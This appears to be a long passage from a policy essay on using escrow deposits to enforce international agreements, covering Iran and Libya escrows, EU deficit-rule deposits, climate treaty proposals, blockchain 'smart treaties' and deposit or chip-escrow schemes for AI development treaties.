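Libya later paid new money into escrow, whereas Iran had mostly used funds that were already frozen. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. A Scottish court convicted a Libyan intelligence officer in 2001. In August 2003 Libya agreed with the families' lawyers to pay up to $10 million for each victim, or $2.7 billion in total. It deposited the full amount at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. Central banks own the bank, and its founding treaties protect its deposits from seizure.

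The families would receive the money in three instalments, each tied to something Libya wanted.

| Condition | Per victim | Total | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The UN lifts its sanctions | $4 million | $1.08 billion | Met in September 2003 |
| The United States lifts its sanctions | $4 million | $1.08 billion | Met in September 2004 |
| The United States takes Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism | $2 million | $0.54 billion | Missed the deadline |

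The original agreement gave the United States eight months to take both of its steps. If it did not, each family would get another $1 million and Libya would get back the rest. Libya extended the deadline more than once, but the United States kept it on the terrorism list, partly because of allegations that Libya had plotted to kill Saudi Arabia's crown prince. In April 2005 Libya's central bank withdrew the remaining $540 million.

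The United States took Libya off the list in June 2006. By then there was no money left in escrow, and Libya did not pay the last instalment of $2 million per victim. The families got it only after Congress passed a law in January 2008 that made it easier for victims of terrorism to seize Libyan state property. That August Libya agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle all outstanding American claims in exchange for immunity from further lawsuits, and the last instalment came out of this sum.

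The terms required the bank in Basel to return the money in 2005. But the last condition depended on the US government, which was not a party to the agreement and lost nothing by missing the deadline. The families lost $2 million each, at least for three years, because of a decision they did not control. The escrow also gave them a financial reason to lobby for Libya in Washington. A treaty that paid its members out of another state's escrow could turn them into advocates for that state in the same way.

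By 2005 Libya had already got both sets of sanctions lifted, so it had less reason to be patient. A schedule that put the largest benefit last would have kept it interested for longer.

### Iran's $6 billion in Qatar

The closest recent parallel to the Algiers Accords also began as a prisoner exchange. In September 2023 Iran released five Americans, and $6 billion that South Korea had paid for Iranian oil moved from a restricted account in South Korea to one in Qatar. The law firm Katten explained at the time that Iran could use the money only for food, agricultural goods, medicine and medical devices, and that none of it could go to Iran's government or to Iranian companies.

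Three weeks later Hamas, an ally of Iran, attacked Israel. The Biden administration blocked the money again, and officials stressed that Washington kept the right to freeze the account completely, according to ARY News' *Iranian source says US has agreed to unfreeze Iranian funds*. Qatar, which held the money, was neutral in that it was on speaking terms with both the United States and Iran, but it did not decide what happened to the money. Iran lost access because of an attack by another group, which the published conditions do not mention. This gave Iran no reason to believe that keeping to the terms of an escrow would protect its money.

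After a war that began in February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes, the money came up again in the June memorandum that Polymarket's users argued over. In the text, published by Iran Watch as *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), the United States promised to make Iran's frozen funds "fully available for use", by procedures that the two sides would work out during the talks. Negotiations on the remaining issues, including Iran's nuclear programme, would start only once the United States had begun to carry out this and several other promises. The memorandum gives no amount, holder or timetable for the funds, and it does not specify who would run the "mechanism" it mentions for monitoring compliance.

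Within two weeks the two sides were giving different accounts. Iran's president announced that Qatar would release the $6 billion and that the money would return to Iran. A US official told reporters it would be spent on American food for the Iranian people (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). American officials also said no frozen assets had been released so far (Associated Press, *Iran's president says $6B in frozen assets in Qatar to be released*, 2026).

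The 60 days set aside for negotiations ended in August without a deal, and both sides had violated the ceasefire, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* (2026). The United States then started a new sanctions campaign. One announcement in the campaign, the U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Strikes Iran’s Global Terrorist Proxy Network*, says officials will now refuse most requests for permission to do business with Iran. The announcement does not mention the money in Qatar, and it is unclear whether Iran has been able to spend any of it.

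### Why some of the money moved

In the arrangements that worked, a third party outside both countries held the money, and neither government could simply tell it what to do. In the Qatar arrangement, one of the two governments could direct the holder. Russia's frozen reserves have a similar weakness.

The conditions were also narrow. Algeria had to confirm that 52 named people had left Iran, and the bank in Basel had to know whether the UN had lifted its sanctions. The Tribunal's task was harder, since it had to judge thousands of commercial disputes, but each award was for a specific sum that the banks could pay without judging the dispute themselves.

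Frozen money helped in 1981 because Iran only had to accept a delay in receiving part of what it was owed, rather than find $1 billion and send it abroad. Libya shows that a state will also put up large sums of new money when it badly wants something in return. A treaty could similarly require deposits when a state is about to gain access to trade, technology or its own frozen funds.

Each country also got something in return for paying. By the time Iran stopped refilling the Security Account, it had long since recovered the assets that the accords released, and a refill would have brought it nothing new. Libya paid in 2008 because it wanted protection from lawsuits.

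### Secret cheating

These accounts secured debts and exchanges, and their conditions were public events that nobody could hide for long. None was meant to catch a state doing something in secret. If a secret violation has a one-in-twenty chance of leading to forfeiture, a $500 million deposit deters it only when the state would gain no more than $25 million.

Libya was cheating while its money was held in Basel. In October 2003, less than a month after the UN lifted its sanctions, Western authorities stopped a ship, the *BBC China*, that was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya for a secret nuclear weapons programme. None of the three conditions on the $2.7 billion mentioned weapons, so the money had no bearing on the programme. Libya gave up the programme that December, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. The hope of getting American sanctions lifted probably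 contributed, but intelligence agencies had found the shipment.

Drafters could instead return a deposit in stages as inspectors confirm that a state is complying. A similar arrangement was used in 2014, when Iran received $4.2 billion of its own frozen oil money in eight instalments under an interim nuclear deal. Two of them, worth $450 million each, depended on the International Atomic Energy Agency confirming that Iran had diluted agreed amounts of its most highly enriched uranium, which inspectors could measure.

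Releasing Iran's money in instalments is the best precedent here for an arms treaty, because the depositor has to prove what it has done and gets nothing if it refuses access. But the inspectors were measuring a stockpile that Iran had declared, so the instalments would have continued while an undeclared enrichment plant stayed hidden. A few years earlier, Iran had been building such a plant inside a mountain near Qom, which it disclosed only in 2009, when Western governments already knew about it.

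## Deposits under the European Union's fiscal rules and in climate proposals

Hostile governments used the escrow accounts for Iran and Libya to settle single disputes. In 1997, the European Union wrote deposits into its permanent rules for governments that share a currency and a court, but no government seems ever to have paid one.

Governments planning the euro worried that a member might borrow too much and leave the others with higher interest rates or the cost of a rescue. The Maastricht Treaty therefore required members to keep their annual budget deficits within 3 percent of GDP. In October 1996, European Voice reported that Germany wanted unlimited fines for breaking the limit and a six-month deadline for demanding the first payment (European Voice 1996). Yves-Thibault de Silguy, the EU's commissioner for economic affairs, preferred fines capped at 0.5 percent of GDP and a nine-month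 deadline. The adopted rules kept his cap and set the deadline at ten months.

### A deposit due after the offence

The terms are in the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1467/97* (1997). Finance ministers, meeting as the Council, would declare a deficit excessive, recommend a correction and then formally order one. If a euro member still did too little, they would demand a deposit that earned no interest. As a percentage of GDP, the first deposit was

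0.2 + (deficit − 3)/10, up to a maximum of 0.5.

A deficit of 4 percent of GDP required a deposit of 0.3 percent of GDP, and a deficit of 6 percent required the maximum deposit. Ministers could demand further deposits in later years. If the government had not corrected its deficit after two years, ministers would normally turn the deposit into a fine. The fines and the interest on deposits would go to euro members without excessive deficits, in proportion to the size of their economies.

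For the first two years, the offender would lose only the interest. At 4 percent a year, a deposit of 0.3 percent of GDP costs 0.024 percent of GDP over two years, a small loss for a government facing an election.

The deposit in the regulation was closer to a fine that a government could earn back. The members had the most leverage over a country before they admitted it to the euro, but they planned to ask for money only after a breach. By then they would depend on the offender to pay, and the treaty required two thirds of the weighted votes of the other euro members for any penalty.

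### France and Germany in 2003

France and Germany both exceeded the limit in 2002. In November 2003 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked ministers to find that neither country had done enough to cut its deficit and to order both to do so. A deposit would have been the next step. Germany's deficit was about 3.5 percent of GDP, so the formula would have set its deposit at 0.25 percent of GDP, or more than €5 billion.

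The ministers put both procedures on hold instead. Only Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain insisted on enforcement. Those four had 20 of the 60 votes that counted in Germany's case, and a decision against Germany needed 40. France and Italy together also had 20, so they could block such a decision with the help of any one other government.

The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the decision to suspend the procedures. But it did not make the ministers adopt the Commission's recommendations. A year later the members relaxed the rules, and the deadline for imposing sanctions is now normally 16 months instead of ten.

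### The 2011 rule for stopping a penalty

After the debt crisis that began in Greece, the EU tried to make penalties harder to block. *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011* lets a penalty recommended by the Commission take effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. Only ministers from euro members other than the accused country can vote. In 2016, when the euro had 19 members, blocking a penalty required votes from at least 13 of the other 18, representing at least 65 percent of their combined population.

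The regulation also came closer to a real deposit. A government that ignored warnings about its budget had to hand over 0.2 percent of GDP even if its deficit was still below 3 percent. This money earned interest. If the deficit later became excessive, the interest stopped, and if the government then failed to act, the deposit became a fine of 0.2 percent. The Commission would therefore already hold the money when the most serious penalty was due. (A companion law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) No 1174/2011* (2011), provides for deposits and fines of 0.1 percent of GDP for other economic imbalances. Nobody seems to have paid those either.)

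But the regulation lets the Commission recommend a smaller penalty or none, because of exceptional economic circumstances or after a reasoned request from the accused government.

### Zero fines for Spain and Portugal

In July 2016 ministers found that Spain and Portugal had failed to take effective action against their deficits, which had been 5.1 and 4.4 percent of GDP in 2015. Neither had lodged a deposit. The normal fine would have been about €2.2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal.

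Both governments asked for leniency. The Commission recommended cancelling the fines, and ministers let the recommendation stand. Under the 2011 rule, ministers could stop the cancellation only if a majority voted against it. The rule was intended to prevent lenient ministers from blocking penalties, but in this case it made the cancellation harder to block. Few ministers favoured strict enforcement anyway. Wolfgang Schäuble, Germany's finance minister and usually a defender of the rules, reportedly lobbied commissioners against a fine.

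The new voting rule had moved the decision from the ministers to the Commission without making it less political. In May 2016 an interviewer asked the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, why the Commission had given France so much leeway on its deficit, and he answered "because it is France". Juncker had signed the 1997 regulation when he chaired the Council.

The threat of a penalty had some force. In late 2018 Italy planned a deficit of 2.4 percent of GDP, and the Commission prepared to open a procedure. Italy cut the plan to about 2 percent, and the Commission dropped the case. Rising interest rates on Italian debt probably also influenced the government, so it is hard to say how much the threat contributed.

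### The fines that ministers did impose

The EU has used another part of the 2011 regulation, which allows fines of up to 0.2 percent of GDP for misreporting deficit or debt figures. In 2015 ministers fined Spain €18.9 million because the region of Valencia had misreported health spending. Spain challenged the fine in court and lost. In 2018 ministers fined Austria €26.8 million over false figures from the province of Salzburg.

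Ministers approved these fines by the ordinary voting procedure, without the help of the special voting rule. The offences were easier to judge than a failure to take "effective action", because investigators could compare the reported figures with the accounts. The fines were also small. Spain's was less than 1 percent of the maximum, and a regional authority was to blame for the false figures.

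A treaty could make false declarations a separate offence, with a modest penalty and a narrow question for judges to decide. Members may be willing to punish a government for declaring a false number even when they would not punish it for the policy the number was used to hide.

### Why the members spared one another

Ministers who judge another government's budget know that their own may be judged next. If the euro had twelve members of equal size and one paid a fine that the other eleven shared, as the 1997 regulation provided, each of the eleven would get 9 percent of it. If a strict precedent means that each would pay a full fine in the same position, leniency is the better choice for any government that puts its chance of being in that position above 9 percent. Many governments could reasonably do so, since most of the EU's members were in deficit procedures at the same time in 2011.

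Later rules removed even the 9 percent share. The 2011 regulation sent the money to the euro area's rescue funds, and since 2024 fines under the 1997 regulation have gone to the EU's general budget. Ministers can no longer vote for a fine to get a share of it, but they also gain nothing directly from being strict.

A fine also increases the deficit it is meant to punish. Spain's would have added 0.2 percent of GDP to its deficit while about a fifth of its workforce was unemployed. Britain had voted to leave the EU only a month earlier, and commissioners worried about the public's reaction to a punishment. Every member benefits from a credible threat of a penalty before a breach, but most would rather not carry it out afterwards.

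This would be less of a problem for an arms treaty, since taking a deposit from a state that has built forbidden missiles doesn't add more missiles. But members might still be lenient because they need the violator's help in another dispute or fear that it would leave the treaty.

### Smaller penalties since 2024

In 2011 the Council of the EU replaced the deposit in its 1997 regulation with a fine, and in 2024 it revised the fine. The maximum is now 0.05 percent of GDP for each six-month period, and the government has to keep paying until it takes effective action. For France the maximum would be about €1.5 billion every six months.

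| Year of the rule | Penalty for an excessive deficit | Vote among the other euro members |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deposit of 0.2 to 0.5 percent of GDP, normally turned into a fine after two years | Two thirds of the weighted votes must support it |
| 2011 | Deposit of 0.2 percent of GDP, turned into a fine if the government does not act | It stands unless a qualified majority rejects it |
| 2024 | Fine of up to 0.05 percent of GDP every six months | A qualified majority must support it |

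The 2011 regulation, with its own deposits and fines, stayed in force alongside the new rule. In October 2025 the European Commission proposed aligning it with the new rule's smaller, more gradual penalties. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments reached a deal on 8 June 2026 that makes the penalties less severe but more automatic, according to Bion's *Agreement between European Parliament and EU Council*. Parliament approved it on 6 October by 450 votes to 135, with 75 abstentions (Votemap's *Anpassning av äldre förordningar om EU:s ekonomiska styrning till reformen från 2024*).

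A smaller fine can deter more than a larger one if ministers are more willing to impose it. A fine of 0.05 percent that offenders pay half the time deters more than a fine of 0.2 percent that nobody pays. But there is no sign yet that ministers will impose the smaller fine. IEU Monitoring (2024) reported that on 26 July 2024 they opened procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy, and found that Romania had not taken effective action. Romania does not use the euro, so these fines do not apply to it. As of late 2026, no euro member seems to have paid a deposit or a fine for an excessive deficit.

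### Canada and the Kyoto Protocol

The penalty in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change was even easier to avoid. A country that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up the difference in the next period, with 30 percent added. Canada was far above its limit when it announced in December 2011 that it would withdraw, and it paid nothing for leaving. Its environment minister said that meeting the target would have cost about C$14 billion.

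Emissions on that scale are hard to hide, so p could have been close to 1. The deposit would then have needed to be about C$14 billion, or 0.8 percent of Canada's GDP, four times the standard euro penalty. A country that withdrew from the treaty would also have had to forfeit its deposit.

### Gerber and Wichardt's refundable deposits

In *Providing Public Goods in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (2009), Anke Gerber and Philipp Wichardt proposed that countries pay deposits before contributing to a common good. Each country decides whether to pay. If every country does, each gets its deposit back as soon as it makes its agreed contribution. If any country refuses, the others get their deposits back and nobody has any further obligation.

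Suppose cutting emissions costs a country $10 billion and brings each of ten countries, including itself, a benefit of $2 billion. If all ten cut, each gains 10 × 2 − 10 = $10 billion. But a country that doesn't cut while the other nine do gains 9 × 2 = $18 billion. Without a deposit, no country cuts and none gains anything.

The temptation to cheat is $8 billion, the difference between 18 and 10. In general, if a contribution costs c and returns b to the contributor, the deposit has to satisfy

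D > c − b.

A deposit of $9 billion reduces a cheater's gain from $18 billion to $9 billion, less than the $10 billion it would get by contributing.

The condition that everyone must join solves a separate problem, which is that each country would gain more by staying out while the others join. If the agreement could take effect with nine members, a country that expected the other nine to join would get $18 billion by staying out and $10 billion by joining. If all ten must join, a country that refuses gets nothing, because its refusal cancels the agreement.

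In a second equilibrium, no country posts a deposit. If two other countries have already refused, a third gains nothing by posting one. The mechanism also gives every country a veto. That might be tolerable among ten similar countries, but a global climate treaty would need the consent of oil exporters that expect to lose from it and could hold out for large payments.

Gerber and Wichardt's model assumes that everyone can see who has contributed. If a cheater forfeits the deposit D only with probability p, the condition becomes pD > c − b, where c is the cost of cutting emissions and b is the country's own benefit from its cut. At p = 0.25, the deposit would have to exceed $32 billion, more than three times the cost of cutting emissions.

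The best feature for a treaty is that the fund keeps each country's deposit until that country has contributed. A delay therefore hurts the country that wants its deposit back, whereas under the 1997 euro rule a delay helped the offender.

### Payments in stages

Jon Hovi, Mads Greaker and colleagues (2012) turned the idea into a design for a climate treaty in *A Credible Compliance Enforcement System for the Climate Regime*. Each country would pay a substantial sum when it ratified the treaty and add to it every year until the period with emissions limits began. At the end of that period, countries that had met their targets would get everything back with interest, and the others would lose part or all of their deposits.

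Paying the deposit in stages makes joining easier. Canada could have reached C$14 billion with seven payments of C$2 billion. The other countries would also learn from a missed payment that a country had lost interest, perhaps before they had spent much on cutting emissions. But later payments may never come, as happened with Iran's Security Account. The first payment should therefore be large, and a country that stops paying should lose what it has already paid.

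### Druzin's deposit as a signal

*The Parched Earth of Cooperation* (Druzin 2016) proposed a Commons Management Fund, possibly under the United Nations, that could hold deposits for any environmental treaty. A regulatory body would investigate alleged breaches. A state would lose part of its deposit for a minor breach and all of it for a major one. States could set the amount as a percentage of GDP so that poorer countries could afford it, and raise it in unstable times. In one version, other members would receive a forfeited deposit as a reward for monitoring.

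The scheme's deposit is meant mainly to reassure the other signatories, and the penalty is secondary. Druzin assumes that states that sign environmental treaties mostly want to comply but fear being the only ones who do. A few departures can then make the remaining states expect more, and the treaty can collapse. Punishing an offender may even speed this up by publicizing the cheating. A large deposit at the start would show that each government is serious, because a government that planned to cheat would not want to risk the money.

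There are two difficulties with this. One is that trust is not enough if cheating pays. In the example with ten countries, a government that is completely sure of the other nine still gains $8 billion by not cutting its own emissions. The deposit changes its decision only by making cheating more expensive, as any other penalty would. (Druzin does suggest setting the deposit just high enough to cancel the gain from cheating, if monitoring is good enough.)

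A deposit is also informative only if a state that plans to cheat expects to lose it. An honest state gets its money back with interest. A dishonest one can post the same deposit at the same cost if it expects the other members to forgive it, as euro ministers have forgiven each other. The deposit can distinguish the two only if the expected loss pD exceeds G, which is the ordinary deterrence condition. Druzin's claim that any deposit is better than none therefore looks too optimistic.

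Climate treaties may also be sturdier than Druzin expected. Druzin warned that even a few departures would probably bring down the Paris Agreement of 2015. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, but no general exodus has followed. This may be partly because the agreement requires so little, and a treaty with billions at stake could be more fragile.

### Deposits in the laboratory

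In *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (2013), Todd Cherry and David McEvoy tested refundable deposits on volunteers who played for money. They found that deposits could support cooperation without an outside authority to punish free riders. The result agrees with Gerber and Wichardt's theory and shows that ordinary people can understand such a scheme well enough to respond to it.

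In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009), Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl studied who joins when groups of four can set up an organisation that makes its members contribute to a common fund. In one version, each unit paid in returned 0.4 units to everyone in the group. If three members contributed 20 units each, they would each get back 24, a profit of 4, while the person who stayed out would get 24 without contributing. Participants often voted down organisations like this, although they would have profited from them, and most of those they set up included all four people.

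In *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2013) tested whether a weaker entry requirement would help. Groups formed no more organisations under it than under a rule that everyone must join. Together the two experiments suggest that people dislike free riders enough to give up money, which supports Gerber and Wichardt's insistence on full membership. They are weaker evidence about a treaty with nearly 200 members, where at least one refusal is almost certain.

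In these laboratory experiments, the rules of the game determine who loses money, as a program does in Ethereum's slashing. There is also no doubt about whether an offence occurred, and the players have no other dealings with one another. Euro ministers had to vote to take money from a government in difficulty, whose minister they would meet again the following month. The laboratory results are good evidence that people respond to a deposit when they expect to lose it for an offence. The European record is better evidence of whether governments would confiscate one, and it is discouraging.

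An experiment closer to the European case would let players vote on whether to waive each forfeiture. It could also make some players miss their targets through bad luck, which would give the others a defensible reason to vote for a waiver.

### States that refuse to pay in

A deposit scheme may attract mainly the states that need it least. A government planning to cheat has an obvious reason not to post billions of dollars, and an honest government can question the scheme's purpose if the likely cheats don't join.

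Druzin replies that a refusal is useful information, since it shows the others which governments are not committed. But knowing that a large polluter is uncommitted does not reduce its emissions, and a committed government may also refuse. If a poor country borrows at 9 percent and its deposit earns 3.5 percent, each billion dollars on deposit costs it $55 million a year, even if it never breaks a rule. Other governments may distrust whoever holds the money, especially since the freeze of Russia's reserves.

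A more promising way to get states to post deposits is to make those that stay out worse off. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined, and eventually every country did. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) proposes a similar measure, a uniform tariff on imports from countries outside the club. A state would then compare the cost of a deposit with the cost of exclusion. If staying out costs it $500 million a year in lost trade, it would accept a $4 billion deposit that costs $220 million a year in extra interest, provided it expects to comply and get the money back.

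A state that plans to cheat may post the deposit to get the trade benefits while its violation remains secret. The deposit therefore still has to exceed G/p, and the gain G now includes the membership benefits the state collects before anyone catches it.

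## Blockchain treaties and escrow for agreements on AI

Governments that trust no bank or international organisation with their deposits could leave the money with a smart contract, a type of computer program. Reinsberg (2020), in *Fully-automated liberalism*, argues that smart contracts could hold states to their promises, and sketches a version of the Paris Agreement in which each member would pay a deposit into a contract. If a member missed its emissions target, the contract would distribute its deposit among people who had planted trees.

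Lehmann (2025), in *Smart treaties*, describes what two governments would have to do to set up such a treaty. The example is a non-aggression pact between two hostile states under which an attacker automatically pays its victim. Lehmann concludes that such a pact is an escrow on a blockchain, with several problems that ordinary escrows do not have.

### Reinsberg's premises and Lehmann's replies

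Reinsberg's argument requires states to hand over the money in advance, because a smart contract cannot withdraw it from a treasury. Lehmann agrees, and compares a smart contract to a ticket machine that can only pay out what is already inside it. But the money has to be cryptocurrency, and its price may fall so far that a state would gain more from breaking the treaty than it would lose in forfeiting its deposit. If the price might halve, a deposit that must never be worth less than $4 billion has to start at $8 billion.

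A state could probably buy $4 billion of bitcoin, since Tesla bought $1.5 billion in a single quarter. Mining that much would be slow, taking about three and a half years for a state that supplied a tenth of the Bitcoin network's computing power in 2024. Selling may be harder than buying, because a sale of that size could push the price down. This matters because the penalty works only if both sides expect to turn the coins back into ordinary money.

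Reinsberg also assumes that the program will carry out the terms as written, and expects governments to trust it with money they would not leave with a less reliable intermediary. Ethereum's history only partly supports this assumption. In June 2016 a thief exploited a programming error to take cryptocurrency worth $50 million from a smart contract. Ethereum's community rewrote the ledger to undo the theft, which showed that enough people acting together can overrule a contract.

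Keys are another weak point, because nobody can reset the secret key that controls a blockchain account. A thief who copies a state's key can take any compensation paid to that state. If the arbiter loses its key, nobody can report a violation, and a hacker who steals that key can send the deposits to either side. The contract is public, so hackers would know which accounts to attack. Reinsberg mentions a design that would help a little, in which the contract pays out when, for example, any two of three parties sign. If the parties were two states and an arbiter, the loss of one key would not freeze the money as long as the other two parties agreed. But if the arbiter lost its key, two states in a dispute over a violation would be unlikely to agree.

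Reinsberg also favours deposits because they bind later governments. If President Obama had staked money on the Paris Agreement, the American withdrawal would have sent it to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in poorer countries. Reinsberg thinks this could have fully neutralised the effect of the withdrawal. That would have taken a very large deposit, and Obama had trouble finding much smaller sums: he promised the same fund $3 billion but had paid $1 billion when he left office, partly because Congress controls spending. A deposit at the bank in Basel that held Libya's money would have bound his successor just as well as one on a blockchain.

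The argument is weakest where it relies on a program to recognise a breach. Reinsberg concedes that, because of the oracle problem, full automation works only for events on a blockchain, but hopes that internet-connected sensors and prediction markets will widen the range. Lehmann objects that somebody must still rule on what happened before a prediction market can pay out, as UMA's voters do for Polymarket. A market could instead settle on its own final price, but then its shares are worth only what traders expect other traders to pay. Anyone who pushed the price high enough would trigger the penalty. Sensors can fail and trigger a payment by mistake, and whoever runs them in effect becomes the arbiter.

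Lehmann is right about this, and the disputes over Polymarket's bets support the same conclusion. But Reinsberg is less enthusiastic than the reply suggests. Reinsberg expects powerful states to stay out of such contracts or promise very little, because punishment would be certain, and warns that a contract that runs by itself must provide for every contingency in advance.

### Money beyond any government's reach

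Lehmann grants that the main advantage of smart treaties is that they put the money outside any nation's jurisdiction. Since the freeze of Russia's reserves, some governments would value that a good deal. The EU cannot change a contract on Ethereum the way it can change the rules that bind Euroclear.

The protection is only partial. Tokens that track the dollar avoid most of the price risk, but a company issues them and can freeze them, as Tether, the largest issuer, has done at the request of law enforcement. Bitcoin and ETH have no issuer, but their prices swing widely. A state would therefore have to choose between a volatile deposit and one that some government could reach through the issuer. The arbiters who decide where the money goes also have to live in some country, and a government that cannot freeze the deposit can pressure them instead.

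A smart contract might therefore suit a modest deposit between two states that can agree on an arbiter but not on a bank. Such pairs must be rare, since even Iran and the United States agreed on Algeria's central bank in 1981.

### An American pledge backed by escrow

Most proposals for AI agreements don't use blockchains. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a scenario in which the United States seems likely to develop AI far more powerful than anyone else's. Other governments might fear that it would use this AI to end their independence, and some might attack first to prevent that. One way for the United States to make a promise of restraint believable would be to place assets in escrow with a third party and lose them if it broke the promise. Patell and Guest present this idea as speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to it today.

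Patell and Guest see three difficulties, beginning with when to return the assets. If the agreement sets a date, a government that planned to attack could wait until it had the assets back. They suggest holding the assets for a long time after the United States reaches a specified level of AI. This would give other countries time to negotiate or catch up, though it would not remove the danger.

The same question arises for a treaty that caps the computing power used to train an AI system. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found that none of the arms control and environmental treaties in a survey lists conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when development can safely continue. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw earlier on four months' notice, which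 is about how long the fastest builders have taken to build a large data centre. A deposit would have to stay locked for much longer than the notice period, as it would under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice.

The size of the deposit is also hard to settle. A deposit large enough to deter an aggressive government may be politically impossible, and Patell and Guest point out that powerful AI could make a country so rich that it would hardly miss a sum that is enormous today. They suggest using assets that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, or a deposit that grows with the economy. But as with museum paintings, nobody can tell how much a government would mind losing artefacts.

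Finally, a country strong enough to overwhelm its rivals might also be able to take the assets back by force. Let s be the chance that it succeeds. The expected penalty then falls from pD to p(1 − s)D, so the deposit has to satisfy

D ≥ G/(p(1 − s)).

At s = 0.5 the required deposit doubles, and at s = 0.9 it is ten times as large. If the country is certain to get the assets back, no deposit is large enough. As a partial remedy, Patell and Guest propose letting the holder destroy the assets as soon as it notices an attack. The attacker would then have to strike the holder and the victim at the same moment, which is harder than striking the victim alone.

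An escrow might be useful even if it could not stop every aggressor. Rival governments may doubt that such powerful AI is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would abuse it. Patell and Guest argue that, given these doubts, a little extra reassurance could be enough to prevent a war. This seems plausible, because a moderate deposit would deter an American government with only a moderate interest in attacking, which would lower the risk that its rivals perceive.

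### AI chips as hostages

Patell and Guest's most practical suggestion is to put AI chips in escrow. The United States would house a large number of them in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely to train and run AI systems. If the United States broke its pledge, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The escrow could last indefinitely because the United States could keep using the chips.

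*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) had already described much the same idea for treaties between rivals. Each state would place some of its computing power in data centres on neutral ground that both sides guard and monitor. A state that left the treaty could not take all of its chips. The rivals could move chips there gradually and at the same pace, so that neither had to take a large risk alone. Using several host countries could keep any one host from demanding concessions by threatening a shutdown. Security is the main technical obstacle. Harack and colleagues know of no public method that protects a data centre against the most capable states, and giving inspectors access makes protection harder.

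*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a commentary, lists a similar option. Members would move key AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. Another option is to build locks into all new AI chips that let them run only while several countries approve. The chips could then stay in their owners' countries, and the other members could disable a withdrawing member's chips by withholding approval.

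Harack and colleagues discuss who should control such approvals. If the rival controls them, it gains arbitrary power over computers that the owner may need for other purposes, though two rivals could accept this risk from each other, much as nuclear powers do. If five countries share control and all must agree, each has a veto, and the destruction of a single key would stop all approvals. Requiring only some of the five to agree avoids both problems.

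Chips come closer to Williamson's ideal hostage than gold or currency reserves do. They are valuable to the owner, but a lock that disabled them if they were seized would make them nearly worthless to the host.

Chips also have disadvantages as a deposit. They lose value within a few years as better ones appear, so the owner would have to keep adding new ones. American companies own most of the AI chips in the United States, so the government might mind losing them less than their price suggests. The host would have to be willing to destroy a superpower's property, and a small neutral country may well decide this is too dangerous. And a state that wanted to break a limit on AI training would presumably do it on hidden chips at home, which would keep working after the host seized the others.

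### Checks with known odds

Patell and Guest's pledge concerns attacks that everyone would notice. A limit on AI training depends much more on p, the probability of finding and proving a violation. The scheme by Faust and colleagues combines deposits held by a smart contract with a detection probability that the designers can choose.

The parties carry out the same joint computation several times, say ten. Each party derives all its random choices from a starting number fixed beforehand, so that others can later reconstruct exactly what it should have done. After the parties have finished, a random selection opens nine of the ten runs. The parties recompute these and compare the results with the messages they received. Someone who cheated in one run has a nine in ten chance of exposure. In general, opening s of t runs gives

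p = s/t.

Quitting after an unlucky selection does not help, because by then the others have enough evidence to prove the fraud.

Faust and colleagues define two guarantees for such a system. The first is that if an honest party detects cheating, at least one cheater loses its deposit. The second is that no honest party loses its deposit, whatever accusations the cheaters make. Both hold with near certainty if the ledger and the contract work correctly. Designers therefore know p and can expect almost no wrongful forfeitures.

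A treaty could apply this method to declared data centres. Suppose a state has 100 of them and files a sealed record each month of all the work its chips have done. A draw selects 30 centres, and inspectors re-run samples of their recorded work at a computing facility that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe partial re-running of this kind in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If a forbidden training run takes place in one of the 100 centres and an inspection always reveals it, p is 0.3. Scher and Thiergart expect violators to spread training over many smaller sites. With five sites, the chance that the draw selects at least one rises to 84 percent.

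Randomly selecting declared data centres for inspection cannot reveal a secret one. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory onward instead of searching for hidden buildings. In *Part III*, the last of a series of reports on AI chips with built-in safeguards, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest thoroughly testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a manufacturer slips in 1,000 tampered devices, the chance that testers pick at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. With 100, the chance is about 10 percent.

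Most of this does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of their methods needed years of research first. Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could verify compliance with rules for data centre computations in 2025, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. Any value of p for an AI treaty signed soon would be a guess.

### What a deposit for a training limit would cost

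Finke expects that, without hardware that lets members stop each other's chips, great powers would comply with a training limit mainly to protect their reputations. A deposit could add a financial reason. Suppose a state gains $10 billion by secretly training a forbidden system, and keeps this gain even if inspectors catch it, because it has hidden copies. The deposit must then be at least the gain divided by the chance of proof, or G/p. If that chance is 0.3, as in the example with declared data centres, the minimum is about $33 billion. If it is 0.05, which may be more realistic for a secret site, the minimum is $200 billion, or roughly 0.6 percent of annual US GDP.

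Honest states have to post the deposit too. Suppose capital costs them 3 percent a year, after subtracting the interest the deposit earns, and they have a 0.5 percent chance each year of losing the deposit by mistake. Their expected yearly cost is 3.5 percent of the deposit.

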